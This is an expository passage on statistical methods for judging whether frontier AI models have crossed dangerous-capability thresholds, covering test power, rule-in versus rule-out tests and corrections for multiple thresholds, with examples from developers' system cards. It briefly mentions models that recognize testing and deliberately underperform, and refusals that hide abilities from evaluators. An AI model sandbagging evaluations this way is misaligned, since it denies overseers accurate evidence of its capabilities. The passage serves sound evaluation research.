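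These figures assume that errors are independent from one look to the next. Extra looks help much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose the test cannot detect the model's ability at all in 15% of real crossings, perhaps because the model refuses the questions or the test leaves out the relevant skill. Chance errors raise the miss rate for a single look to 20%. Raising an alarm if any of three looks exceeds the cutoff then reduces the miss rate only to 15%, and even a hundred looks would do no better. To lower it further, the developer would have to change the test, for example by using a version of the model trained not to refuse.

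The same caution applies to verdicts at successive releases. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic judged six times that a new model had not crossed its automated R&D threshold, for Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. If all six models had crossed it, and each verdict had an independent 80% chance of detecting this, the chance of six misses would be about 1 in 16,000.

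But the verdicts depended on each other. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) noted that the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the same two reasons as for Mythos 5. A mistake in June would probably have carried over to the later models, so the six verdicts are much weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a similar warning about red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or a different random starting point. If the model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, all the trials may fail for the same reason.

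### A model in which some crossings are never found

The formula for the average delay implies that the developer always finds a crossing eventually. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the developer may never find it. The model places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The danger of AI systems increases by one unit per time step. Each test checks for a particular level of danger, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected.

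Two assumptions make the model simple to solve. First, a test for a level that the AI system hasn't reached always comes back negative, so there are no false alarms. Second, a test gives the same result when the evaluator repeats it on a more advanced system, so only tests aimed at newly reached levels add information. The second assumption is an extreme form of the shared blind spot. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the chance that the evaluator still hasn't noticed the crossing when the system is x units past the threshold is e^(−kx), where e is about 2.718.

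Bova and colleagues compare two evaluators, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Their results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit. The better evaluator detects the crossing after 0.5 time steps on average, and the weaker one after 1.5. At the end of the scale, five units past the threshold, the weaker evaluator still has an 8% chance of not having detected the crossing (e^(−0.5 × 5)), while the better one almost never misses it.

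In the next scenario, the detection rate falls to 0.1 for both evaluators above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the resources to design harder tests. The better evaluator now has about a 10% chance of missing the crossing, and the weaker one about a 40% chance. The weaker evaluator's average delay improves from 1.5 to 1.27 time steps even though its testing has become worse, because the average includes only the crossings it finds, and it now finds few except the ones it notices early. A developer that judged its testing program by how quickly it had detected past crossings could likewise think its testing had improved when it had become worse.

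If the threshold is in the poorly tested region, both evaluators have more than an 80% chance of missing the crossing. If they instead test mostly above level 6 and the detection rate there is high, they find most crossings, but about one time step later. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between the most severe dangers and levels close to what current systems can do.

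The exact percentages come from invented detection rates. Bova and colleagues considered applying their model to evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another organization that tests frontier models, but found it hard to infer detection rates from the published results. They also expect their assumptions to fail in practice, since real tests produce false positives and real dangers do not fit on one scale. Their model therefore has no bearing on the 34% and 91% figures. Its general lesson, that a gap in the tests just above a threshold can hide the fact that an AI model has crossed it, does not depend on the exact rates. Anthropic came close to having such a gap when most of its autonomy tests became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6 and it turned to a staff survey.

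### How much power real test sets have

The 80% power in the running example is generous by the standards of published safety tests. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used sets of test questions and prompts to detect that one model produces harmful output half as often as another, at 0.5% of prompts instead of 1%. The estimates come from 8,000 simulated comparisons for each case, with a significance level of 5%. No set reached 80%:

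| Test set | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (a subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, using the same shift of 2.49 standard errors as in the running example. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p × (1 − p), where p is the harm rate. This gives 0.0099 for the first model and 0.005 for the second, for a total of about 0.0149. Dividing by the square of the difference between the rates (0.005 × 0.005) gives 595, and multiplying by the square of 2.49 gives roughly 3,680. Comparing a single model with a fixed rate of 1% would take fewer prompts, about 2,000, because only one of the two rates is uncertain.

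More frequent harm is easier to measure. When the higher rate is 8% instead of 1%, half of the eight sets have enough power. Kaur also stresses that a test too small to compare two models can still put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate. If a model gives no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence. Such a limit is less useful for rare harms, because a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output in 520 prompts, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

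The real power may be lower still, because test prompts often come in groups built from the same template. If the prompts are in groups of 25 and the correlation between results within a group is 0.1, the variance is 3.4 times as large as for independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry as much information as 153 independent ones. Repeating prompts has the same drawback. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with a response worse than a standard refusal. Because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, the 1,640 responses count for fewer than 1,640 independent results.

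Kaur's percentages don't transfer directly to capability thresholds, because the harm rates are assumptions and the sets differ in purpose. For example, XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests meant to reveal models that refuse too much. Most of the other sets measure how a model behaves, while threshold checks measure what it can do. But capability tests are often smaller than any of these sets, so they could realistically have low power too. If each of the hypothetical developer's checks had AdvBench's 22.6% power instead of 80%, the chance of missing at least one of three crossings would be 99%, and the average delay before detecting a crossing would be 3.4 releases, or about seven months.

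## Choosing whether to prove a crossing or its absence

A developer whose tests have low statistical power usually ends up keeping the assumption it started from. In the running example, it assumes that the model is below the threshold, so the tests rarely lead to an alarm, even when the model has crossed it. If it assumed that the model had reached the threshold, the same tests would rarely let it conclude that any model was below. The starting assumption also determines whether a correction for multiple comparisons makes the developer more or less cautious.

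### Two verdicts on the same score

The checks in the running example are rule-in tests. A rule-out test instead assumes that the model has reached the threshold until the data show otherwise. A model exactly at the threshold scores more than 1.645 standard errors below it 5% of the time, so at the 5% significance level the developer clears a model only if it scores that low, and otherwise treats the threshold as crossed.

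The two tests give opposite verdicts for any score between −1.645 and 1.645. Suppose an evaluation has 38 tasks and a model at the threshold would pass half of them. A model that passes between 14 and 24 tasks then raises no alarm under the first test but is not cleared by the second. The table shows how often each test leads to an alarm at different levels of true ability.

| True ability relative to the threshold | Alarm from a rule-in test | Alarm from a rule-out test |
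|---|---|---|
| 2.49 standard errors below | Almost never | 20% |
| 1 standard error below | 0.4% | 74% |
| At the threshold | 5% | 95% |
| 1 standard error above | 26% | 99.6% |
| 2.49 standard errors above | 80% | Almost always |

The rule-out test catches nearly every crossing, including marginal ones, but it also raises an alarm for most models slightly below the threshold. A developer can reduce these false alarms by ruling out only crossings large enough to matter, which in the example means 2.49 standard errors. The test would then clear any model scoring less than 0.84 standard errors above the threshold (2.49 − 1.645). It would miss 5% of such crossings, compared with 20% for the rule-in test, but raise false alarms for 20% of models just below the threshold, compared with 5%. The figures that follow use the stricter version, which rules out any crossing.

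### Which way a correction pushes

A simple correction for eight tests lowers the significance level of each one from 5% to about 0.6%.

In a rule-in test, this raises the cutoff from 1.645 to 2.50 standard errors above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm for a model just below the threshold falls from 5% to 0.6%. But a model 2.49 standard errors above the threshold now scores almost exactly at the cutoff on average, so the developer misses the crossing about 50% of the time instead of 20%. If a model has crossed three thresholds by that much, the average number of missed crossings rises from 0.6 to 1.5.

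In a rule-out test, the same change lowers the score needed for clearance from −1.645 to −2.50. This reduces the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold from 5% to 0.6%, but raises the chance of failing to clear a model 2.49 standard errors below the threshold from 20% to 50%. If a model is that far below all eight thresholds, the average number of false alarms per release rises from 1.6 to 4.

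The objection that corrections are not precautionary therefore holds for rule-in tests but not for rule-out tests. A developer that corrects its rule-out tests for the number of thresholds it checks requires stronger evidence of safety at each one. This also produces more false alarms, and whether the added caution justifies them is a separate question.

### Requiring every test to clear the model

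The developer may also want a single verdict on all eight thresholds, for example to decide whether it can launch a model without new safeguards. It could use rule-in tests and raise an alarm if any score exceeds its cutoff. A model just below all eight thresholds would then have a 34% chance of a false alarm if the errors are independent, so the developer would need a correction to reduce that chance to 5%.

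Another rule is to use rule-out tests and clear the model only if every test clears it. Both rules raise an alarm when even one of the eight scores is too high. They differ in where the cutoff lies and in which error the significance level limits. Under the second rule, the chance of wrongly clearing the whole set stays at or below alpha with no correction, as a short proof shows:

1. Suppose the model has reached at least one threshold, and call it threshold k.
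2. The developer clears the set only if all eight tests clear the model, which cannot happen unless test k does.
3. The chance of clearing the set is therefore no greater than the chance that test k clears the model.
4. Test k is a rule-out test and the model has reached threshold k, so that chance is at most alpha.

The result holds for any number of thresholds and any correlation between the tests' errors, because the proof makes no assumption about either. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The assumption that the developer tries to reject is a union (the model has reached threshold 1, or threshold 2, and so on), and rejecting it requires an intersection of results, because every test must show that the model is below that test's threshold. The statistician Roger Berger set out the argument in 1982 for a buyer who accepts a product only if it meets all of several standards.

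The real error rate is often much lower than alpha. If a model is exactly at one threshold and 2.49 standard errors below the other seven, and the errors are independent, the developer wrongly clears it on all eight about 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.8^7). The error rate comes close to 5% only when the other seven tests are almost certain to clear the model.

The guarantee covers only the verdict on the whole set. If the developer acts on each test separately, dropping biological safeguards when the biological test clears the model and cyber safeguards when the cyber test does, the chance of at least one wrong clearance grows with the number of tests. For a model exactly at three thresholds, that chance is 14% (1 − 0.95^3). Holding it to 5% would require a correction, which here would make the developer more cautious.

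Requiring proof that a model is below every threshold means that safe models will often raise alarms. Suppose a model is far enough below all eight thresholds that each test has an 80% chance of clearing it. If the tests are independent, the chance of clearing all eight is 0.8^8, or about 17%. A developer that released six such models a year would get only about one through without an alarm. If a model were only one standard error below one of the thresholds and as far below the others as before, its chance of clearing all eight would drop to about 5%.

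Correlated errors make it more likely that a safe model clears all eight tests, because the tests then tend to clear it together. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two scores, the chance rises from 17% to about 42%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 80%. The developer can also use larger tests. If errors are independent, it needs about a 97% chance of clearing each test to have an 80% chance of clearing them all, which takes roughly twice as many tasks per test (78 instead of 38).

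### Acting on a threshold that a developer cannot exclude

Developers rarely run formal rule-out tests, but some of their decisions follow the same logic. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, the lower chemical and biological threshold. It had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having this ability. Because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable, Anthropic treated it the same way and applied its usual CB-1 protections, which include rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards.

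Carrying a verdict forward in this way saves a check at every later release, but it also carries forward any false alarm. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are already in place, which makes an early mistake less likely to be noticed. A precautionary verdict can also start to look like a finding. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but from the biological test results it concludes only that the model may have crossed the threshold.

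OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach in biology, where the High threshold is meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats. OpenAI ran four automated tests of laboratory knowledge. It compared Astra's results on three of them with the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and its results on the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, with the experts' consensus answers. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculated the score with every refusal counted as a success.

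| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the four adjusted scores exceed their cutoffs. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution and kept the safeguards for that level in place. It said laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change this conclusion, which gives the company a way to reverse a false alarm.

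The result of the tacit knowledge test depended on whether refusals counted as successes. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or partly avoided another 16. If a model at the threshold would average 80%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The raw score of 63.3% is low enough to rule out a crossing at the 5% level. Counting the other 16 as correct gives 90%, which is high enough to show a crossing. This is a worst-case assumption, since Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong. It makes sense for a company trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it would be a poor way to prove that the model has one.

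Astra scored below the cutoff on only one of the four tests. Its adjusted score on published protocols was 45.4%, which is 1.8 standard errors below the 54% cutoff. That would pass a rule-out test at the 5% level, but it would fail if OpenAI corrected for having run four tests, because the score would then need to be about 2.2 standard errors below the cutoff.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks and acted before it had reached a firm conclusion. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements,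 restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all autonomous use of the model.

OpenAI concluded on September 1, after further testing, that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In the most important tests, experts gave the model a goal and watched without helping. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. However, OpenAI reported that the security company Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. If OpenAI had waited for proof of a crossing, it would have spent more than three weeks developing Astra without the stronger controls.

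### Keeping the verdict of "not crossed"

On February 10, 2026, on the page that records changes to its policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then known as AI R&D-4, which dealt with fully automating entry-level research work. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case identifying the main risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explaining how it had reduced them.

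Anthropic kept its verdict but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In effect, it produced much of the documentation required for a crossing without declaring one. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current threshold requires AI to replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress. It is harder to reach than the old one, so a crossing is easier to rule out.

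Even so, METR judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage. By September, Anthropic itself reported less confidence, because its most concrete tests had become too easy and there were early signs of acceleration. In early November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew attention to Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. In it, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

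In September, Anthropic gave two reasons for its verdict on Mythos 5.1, and they put the burden of proof in different places. The first, that the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers, is a claim that an ability is absent. The second, that Anthropic does not observe a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, reads like the result of a rule-in test. A developer whose measurements are too imprecise to show a doubling can truthfully report that it has not observed one.

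Whether METR's later estimate counts as crossing a threshold can depend on the burden of proof. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and Mowshowitz gives the interval for its overall finding of a rough doubling as about 1.3 to 3. Because this interval includes 2, a rule-in test for a doubling would treat the threshold as uncrossed, and a rule-out test would treat it as crossed. To rule out a doubling with an estimate of 1.9, METR would need an interval that ended no more than 0.1 above the estimate, instead of about 1.1. That would take around a hundred times as much data, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. If the true rate is this close to the threshold, a strict rule-out test would lead to an alarm in almost every case.

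The rule for combining evidence can also favor a verdict of "not crossed". For CB-2, the higher biological threshold, Anthropic listed four weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 that it considers disqualifying: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misleading accounts of earlier research, and poor technical calibration, such as plans that ignore the limits of a laboratory. If CB-2 requires all four skills, lacking any one of them is enough to clear a model, and each weakness the company checks for adds a chance of clearing a dangerous model by mistake. If each judgement had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a model that had reached CB-2 would have a 19% chance of being cleared (1 − 0.95^4). This rule is the reverse of the intersection-union test and would need a correction to keep the rate of missed crossings at 5%.

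Most of Anthropic's evidence for the weaknesses also came from an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and it suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. It saw similar faults in the final version and reported modestly lower confidence as a result. It also gave Mythos 5.1 the wider restrictions on biological research that it had chosen for Mythos 5 but had not applied to the weaker Opus 5.

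OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. On one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's own research. OpenAI described this score as below its cutoff but didn't give the cutoff in the text. With so few problems, a score of 78% rules out a crossing at the 5% level only if the cutoff is at least about 87%. If the cutoff was 80%, a model at the threshold could easily have scored 78%.

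OpenAI's method for its Critical threshold in biology is closer to an intersection-union test. The threshold concerns help for experts who want to develop dangerous new agents. OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached it because the model scored below the cutoff on all four of the company's current tests of biological design, three of them new. When a model must score low on every test of a threshold to be cleared, the chance of missing a crossing is no higher than it would be with the best of those tests alone, so one good test would be enough to protect OpenAI from this mistake. But the company calls its cutoffs preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. No one can check whether any of the four tests would catch a crossing, because no model is known to have reached the Critical threshold.

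## Correcting for many thresholds within one release

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs rule-in tests on a new model at all eight thresholds and gets the p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045, 0.20 and 0.60. At the 5% level, the six smallest raise alarms. To control false alarms across the whole release, the developer needs stricter limits for some or all of the tests. The table shows the limits under three standard corrections. A p-value above its limit usually raises no alarm.

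| Threshold | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Cyberattacks, lower | 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 |
| AI research, lower | 0.011 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| Biology, higher | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Manipulation, lower | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 |
| AI research, higher | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.0375 |
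| Cyberattacks, higher | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.04375 |
| Manipulation, higher | 0.60 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight tests, the limit for each test is 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, and only the lower biology threshold raises an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 8 × 0.625%, or 5%, no matter how the tests' errors are related.

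It also holds whichever thresholds the model has crossed, which statisticians call strong control of the family-wise error rate. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* explains that weak control applies only when every null hypothesis is true, which here would mean that the model had crossed no thresholds. A developer needs strong control because a model that has crossed one threshold can still cause a false alarm at another.

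Holm's method, published in 1979, improves on Bonferroni by relaxing the limit after each alarm. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on. The developer raises an alarm for each p-value until one exceeds its limit, then stops. In the example, 0.001 is below 0.00625, but 0.008 is above 0.00714, so the developer raises only one alarm.

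The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's. Suppose the model is really below five of the eight thresholds. Before its first false alarm, the method can have raised at most three correct ones, so the limit at that point is at most 0.05 / 5, or 1%. A false alarm therefore requires a p-value of 1% or less for at least one of those five thresholds, and the chance of that is at most 5 × 1% = 5%. The same argument works for any number of uncrossed thresholds.

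Holm's method never raises fewer alarms than Bonferroni and, as *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out, requires no assumption about how the p-values are related. Hochberg's similar method, which does require such an assumption, uses Holm's limits but starts from the largest p-value and stops at the first that meets its limit. It also gives one alarm here.

Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is small unless the model has crossed many thresholds. If it has crossed three of the eight by 2.49 standard errors each, Bonferroni has about 50% power to detect each crossing. If Holm has already detected two of them, it tests the third at 0.05 / 6, with about 54% power.

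With one alarm, the developer would strengthen its safeguards for the lower biology threshold and could say that the risk of any false alarm in the release was at most 5%, but not that the model was below the other seven thresholds. In the textbook *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) explains that a researcher who doesn't reject a test's starting assumption makes no claim, so a missed effect is "in a sense not an error at all". That makes sense for a scientist who doesn't publish, but a developer that raises no alarm goes on to release the model without the extra safeguards.

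The developer should still consider the five rejected alarms. If a model were just below all eight thresholds and the errors were independent, six or more uncorrected alarms would occur in about one release in 2.5 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the rate would be about one in 190. So the model has probably crossed several thresholds, or else something is inflating many of its scores. The developer cannot use Bonferroni or Holm to determine which explanation is right, because these methods are designed to identify particular thresholds with little risk of error.

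### Benjamini-Hochberg and the false discovery rate

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, so it allows more false alarms when there are more alarms in total. The developer again sorts the p-values, but compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/8, the next with 0.05 × 2/8, and so on up to 0.05 × 8/8. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that one and all smaller ones, even those that exceeded their own limits. In the example, the fifth p-value, 0.030, is within its limit of 0.03125 and no later one passes, so there are five alarms.

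The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the errors are independent or positively related in a particular technical sense. One-sided tests on normally distributed scores meet this condition if no two scores have a negative correlation, so it holds in the running example. A developer that doesn't want to assume this can use the Benjamini-Yekutieli variant, which works for any kind of dependence, according to *FDRestimation*. For eight tests, the variant divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or about 2.72. That would leave one alarm, the same as Bonferroni.

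In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used another variant that allows any dependence between tests. It replaces p-values with e-values, which measure the evidence against a starting assumption and average at most 1 when that assumption is true. They applied it to AI systems that search for patterns in another model's behavior. Without it, 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were false. The method reduced this to around the 10% target, but the systems found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries.

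It would be stricter still with the eight p-values. For a single alarm at the 5% level, the basic version needs an e-value of at least 160 (8 / 0.05). The largest e-value the team's conversion formula can give for a p-value of 0.001 is about 53. The other seven p-values aren't small enough to justify raising several alarms together either, so the developer would raise none. E-values calculated directly from the test data could be larger.

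### Interpreting the rate when there are few alarms

A 5% false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole release, so it doesn't mean that any given alarm has a 5% chance of being false. If a release raises five alarms, the share that are false must be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. At a 5% rate, a developer would need around 20 alarms before it could expect one to be false, and it would rarely find out which.

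The average can also hide very uneven results. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) describes a procedure that meets its target exactly, yet produces too many false rejections in half of the trials and finds nothing in the other half. This is possible because a release with no alarms counts as having a false share of zero, which lowers the average. *Sample size and positive false discovery rate control for multiple testing* warns that when there are some rejections, a large proportion or even almost all of them can be false. In the extreme case, where a model is just below all eight thresholds, Benjamini-Hochberg would raise an alarm in 5% of releases, and all of those alarms would be false.

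The method also lets the result at one threshold affect the evidence needed at another. In the example, the p-value of 0.030 raises an alarm for manipulation only because four other p-values are smaller. If the p-value for the higher biology threshold had been 0.040 instead of 0.020, 0.030 would be fourth in the list, with a limit of 0.025. Neither it nor any later p-value would meet its limit, so the manipulation alarm would disappear even though the manipulation result had not changed.

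Thresholds that the developer already knows the model has crossed cause a more serious problem. Suppose four of the eight are already known to be crossed and have p-values close to zero, while the model is just below the four that are still open, and the errors are independent. The four certain alarms take the first four ranks, so the smallest open p-value is compared with 0.03125 instead of the 0.0125 that would apply if the developer tested only the open thresholds. The chance of at least one false alarm at an open threshold is then about 12%. The false discovery rate is only 2.5% because the four correct alarms count toward the total, but the developer already knew about those four, and any new alarm would be false.

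For this reason a developer should leave settled thresholds out of the calculation. If it can tolerate one false alarm per release but not two, it could instead limit the chance of two or more. This error rate counts false alarms directly, so it is easier to interpret when there are few tests. A simple method is to double the Bonferroni limit to 0.0125, which keeps the chance of two or more false alarms at or below 5%. In the example, this would raise three alarms, for the lower thresholds in biology, cyberattacks and AI research. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* covers such error rates and notes that the number of false rejections people will tolerate often increases with the total number of rejections.

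### Resampling

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relation between the tests' errors. That is more caution than the developer needs if the errors are correlated. Resampling methods estimate the correlation from the data itself. The simplest is called max-T, where T stands for the test score:

1. Calculate each test's score in standard errors.
2. Create thousands of artificial data sets with no real effect. One way is to shuffle at random which of two models gave which answer to a question. Another is the bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats, and recenters the results around zero.
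3. In each artificial data set, recalculate all of the scores and record the largest.
4. Set the cutoff at the value that the largest score exceeds in only 5% of the artificial data sets.

The developer must shuffle or draw each question's results together across all the tests to preserve the correlations between them. The Westfall-Young method also uses shuffled data, but usually records the smallest p-value instead of the largest score. Like Holm's method, it can relax the limit after each rejection. The Romano-Wolf method adds similar steps to the bootstrap version of max-T.

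All of these methods aim to limit the family-wise error rate and work with correlated tests, but the artificial data must closely imitate data with no effect. For shuffling, this means the two models' answers must be interchangeable when there is no real difference between the models. The bootstrap's guarantee is only approximate and can fail when there are few questions.

If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the developer could estimate it accurately, max-T would lower the cutoff from 2.50 to 2.38 standard errors and raise power from 50% to about 54%.

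A developer would struggle to get even this gain for eight thresholds in four domains. The biology and cyberattack tests use different tasks, so resampling the tasks gives scores that vary independently. The more important correlation comes from features of the whole release, such as a tendency to refuse questions in every domain or a prompting set-up that suits the model unusually well. Every resampled data set contains the same features, so resampling can't measure how much they would vary. Shuffling also requires a second model for comparison, ideally one exactly at the threshold, which doesn't exist.

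Resampling is more useful when several results come from the same tasks, such as the four comparisons Anthropic made on its RNA design test, or the results of running one set of tasks under three prompting set-ups. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* applies the idea to researchers who analyze one question in several ways and report only the smallest p-value. A developer that reported only its most alarming set-up would be doing the same, and could use the adjustment to calculate how small the smallest of the three p-values should be by chance.

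### Testing the levels in order

A model normally can't reach the higher threshold in a domain without reaching the lower one, so the developer can test the two in order. It divides the 5% equally among the four domains and tests the lower threshold in each at 1.25%. It tests the higher threshold in a domain, also at 1.25%, only if the lower test raised an alarm.

The second test adds nothing to the chance of a false alarm in the domain, as one can see by considering where the model might be:

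- **Below both levels.** Any false alarm must begin with one at the lower level, and the chance of that is at most 1.25%.
- **Between the levels.** An alarm at the lower level is correct, so only the higher test can be wrong, again with a chance of at most 1.25%.
- **Above both levels.** No alarm can be false.

Adding up the chances of a false alarm in the four domains gives at most 5%, whatever the correlation between tests. With the example's p-values, the lower tests for biology (0.001), cyberattacks (0.008) and AI research (0.011) all raise alarms. The lower test for manipulation (0.030) does not, so its higher threshold is not tested. The three higher tests that are run all have p-values above 0.0125, so they raise no alarms. The developer therefore gets three alarms, compared with one under Bonferroni or Holm, with the same 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm.

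Drug trials use the same approach, which statisticians call fixed-sequence testing. It is one of the methods in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, on trials that measure several outcomes. The guidance stresses that companies should specify all outcomes and analyses in advance. A developer would likewise need to fix the order before seeing any scores. The argument above would fail if the developer first tested whichever level looked more alarming.

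If both tests in a domain raise alarms, the developer can also pass that domain's 1.25% error budget on to the other domains. BIO, a trade group for biotechnology companies, pointed out in a letter to the FDA that Bonferroni, Holm and fixed-sequence testing are all special cases of one graphical approach, in which arrows on a diagram show where each test's share of the budget goes after a rejection.

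Ordered testing helps less if the developer has already settled the lower levels. Claude Mythos 5.1 had four open thresholds, one in each of four domains. Deciding those four independently would have split the 5% the same way, with 1.25% each, so ordered testing would not have helped Anthropic.

When the levels are not nested, a model can reach the higher level before the lower one. The limit on false alarms still holds, because it depends only on the developer fixing the order of the tests in advance. But the procedure can miss a crossing, because if the lower test raises no alarm, there can be no alarm at the higher level, however high the model scores there.

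This could happen if the levels describe different abilities, as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 do. A model might be good at designing new weapons and poor at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The two conditions for Anthropic's automated R&D threshold are not nested either, because AI could double the pace of research without replacing the whole staff. Neither condition naturally comes first.

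Even when the abilities are nested, the tests for them may also not be. A model may refuse the simpler questions in the lower test, or the lower test may leave out a skill that the higher one covers.

One safeguard is to keep part of the domain's budget for the higher test. For example, the developer could test the lower level at 1%, then test the higher level at the full 1.25% if the lower test raised an alarm and at 0.25% otherwise. A score 2.81 standard errors above the higher threshold would raise an alarm even if the lower test did not. This fallback rule lowers power at the lower level from 60% to 56%, and the total chance of a false alarm in the domain is still at most 1.25%.

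Rule-out tests go in the reverse order. A model below the lower level is also below the higher one, so the developer should first try to rule out the higher level, and try to rule out the lower one only if that succeeds.

### The cost in power

The table compares the corrections in the running example, for a crossing of 2.49 standard errors on a test of 38 tasks. The ordered testing figures are for the lower level in each domain.

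| Method | Significance level per test | Cutoff in standard errors | Power | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 1.645 | 80% | 38 |
| Ordered testing | 1.25% | 2.24 | 60% | 59 |
| Max-T, correlation 0.5 | 0.87% | 2.38 | 54% | 64 |
| Bonferroni | 0.625% | 2.50 | 50% | 69 |

A Bonferroni test therefore needs about 1.8 times as much data as an uncorrected test to detect crossings equally often. The uncorrected test needs a shift of 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors and the Bonferroni test needs 2.50 + 0.84, and the data required grows with the square of that shift. Without the extra data, the average delay in detecting a crossing rises from about two weeks to two months if the developer keeps testing at every release. With ordered testing, the delay is about six weeks.

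Ordered testing also has about 60% power at the higher level if the two levels are far enough apart. If the gap between them is 2.49 standard errors, a model that far above the higher level is 4.97 standard errors above the lower one and will almost always pass the lower test. Benjamini-Hochberg isn't in the table because its power at one threshold depends on the scores at the others.

Correction mainly makes it harder to detect models that have only just crossed a threshold. A model four standard errors above a threshold triggers an alarm 99% of the time without correction and 93% of the time with Bonferroni.

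### Corrections in language-model evaluations

Several studies from 2026 measured the effect of these corrections on real or simulated language-model scores. They compared models with each other, which is easier than comparing a model with a threshold because the models can answer the same questions.

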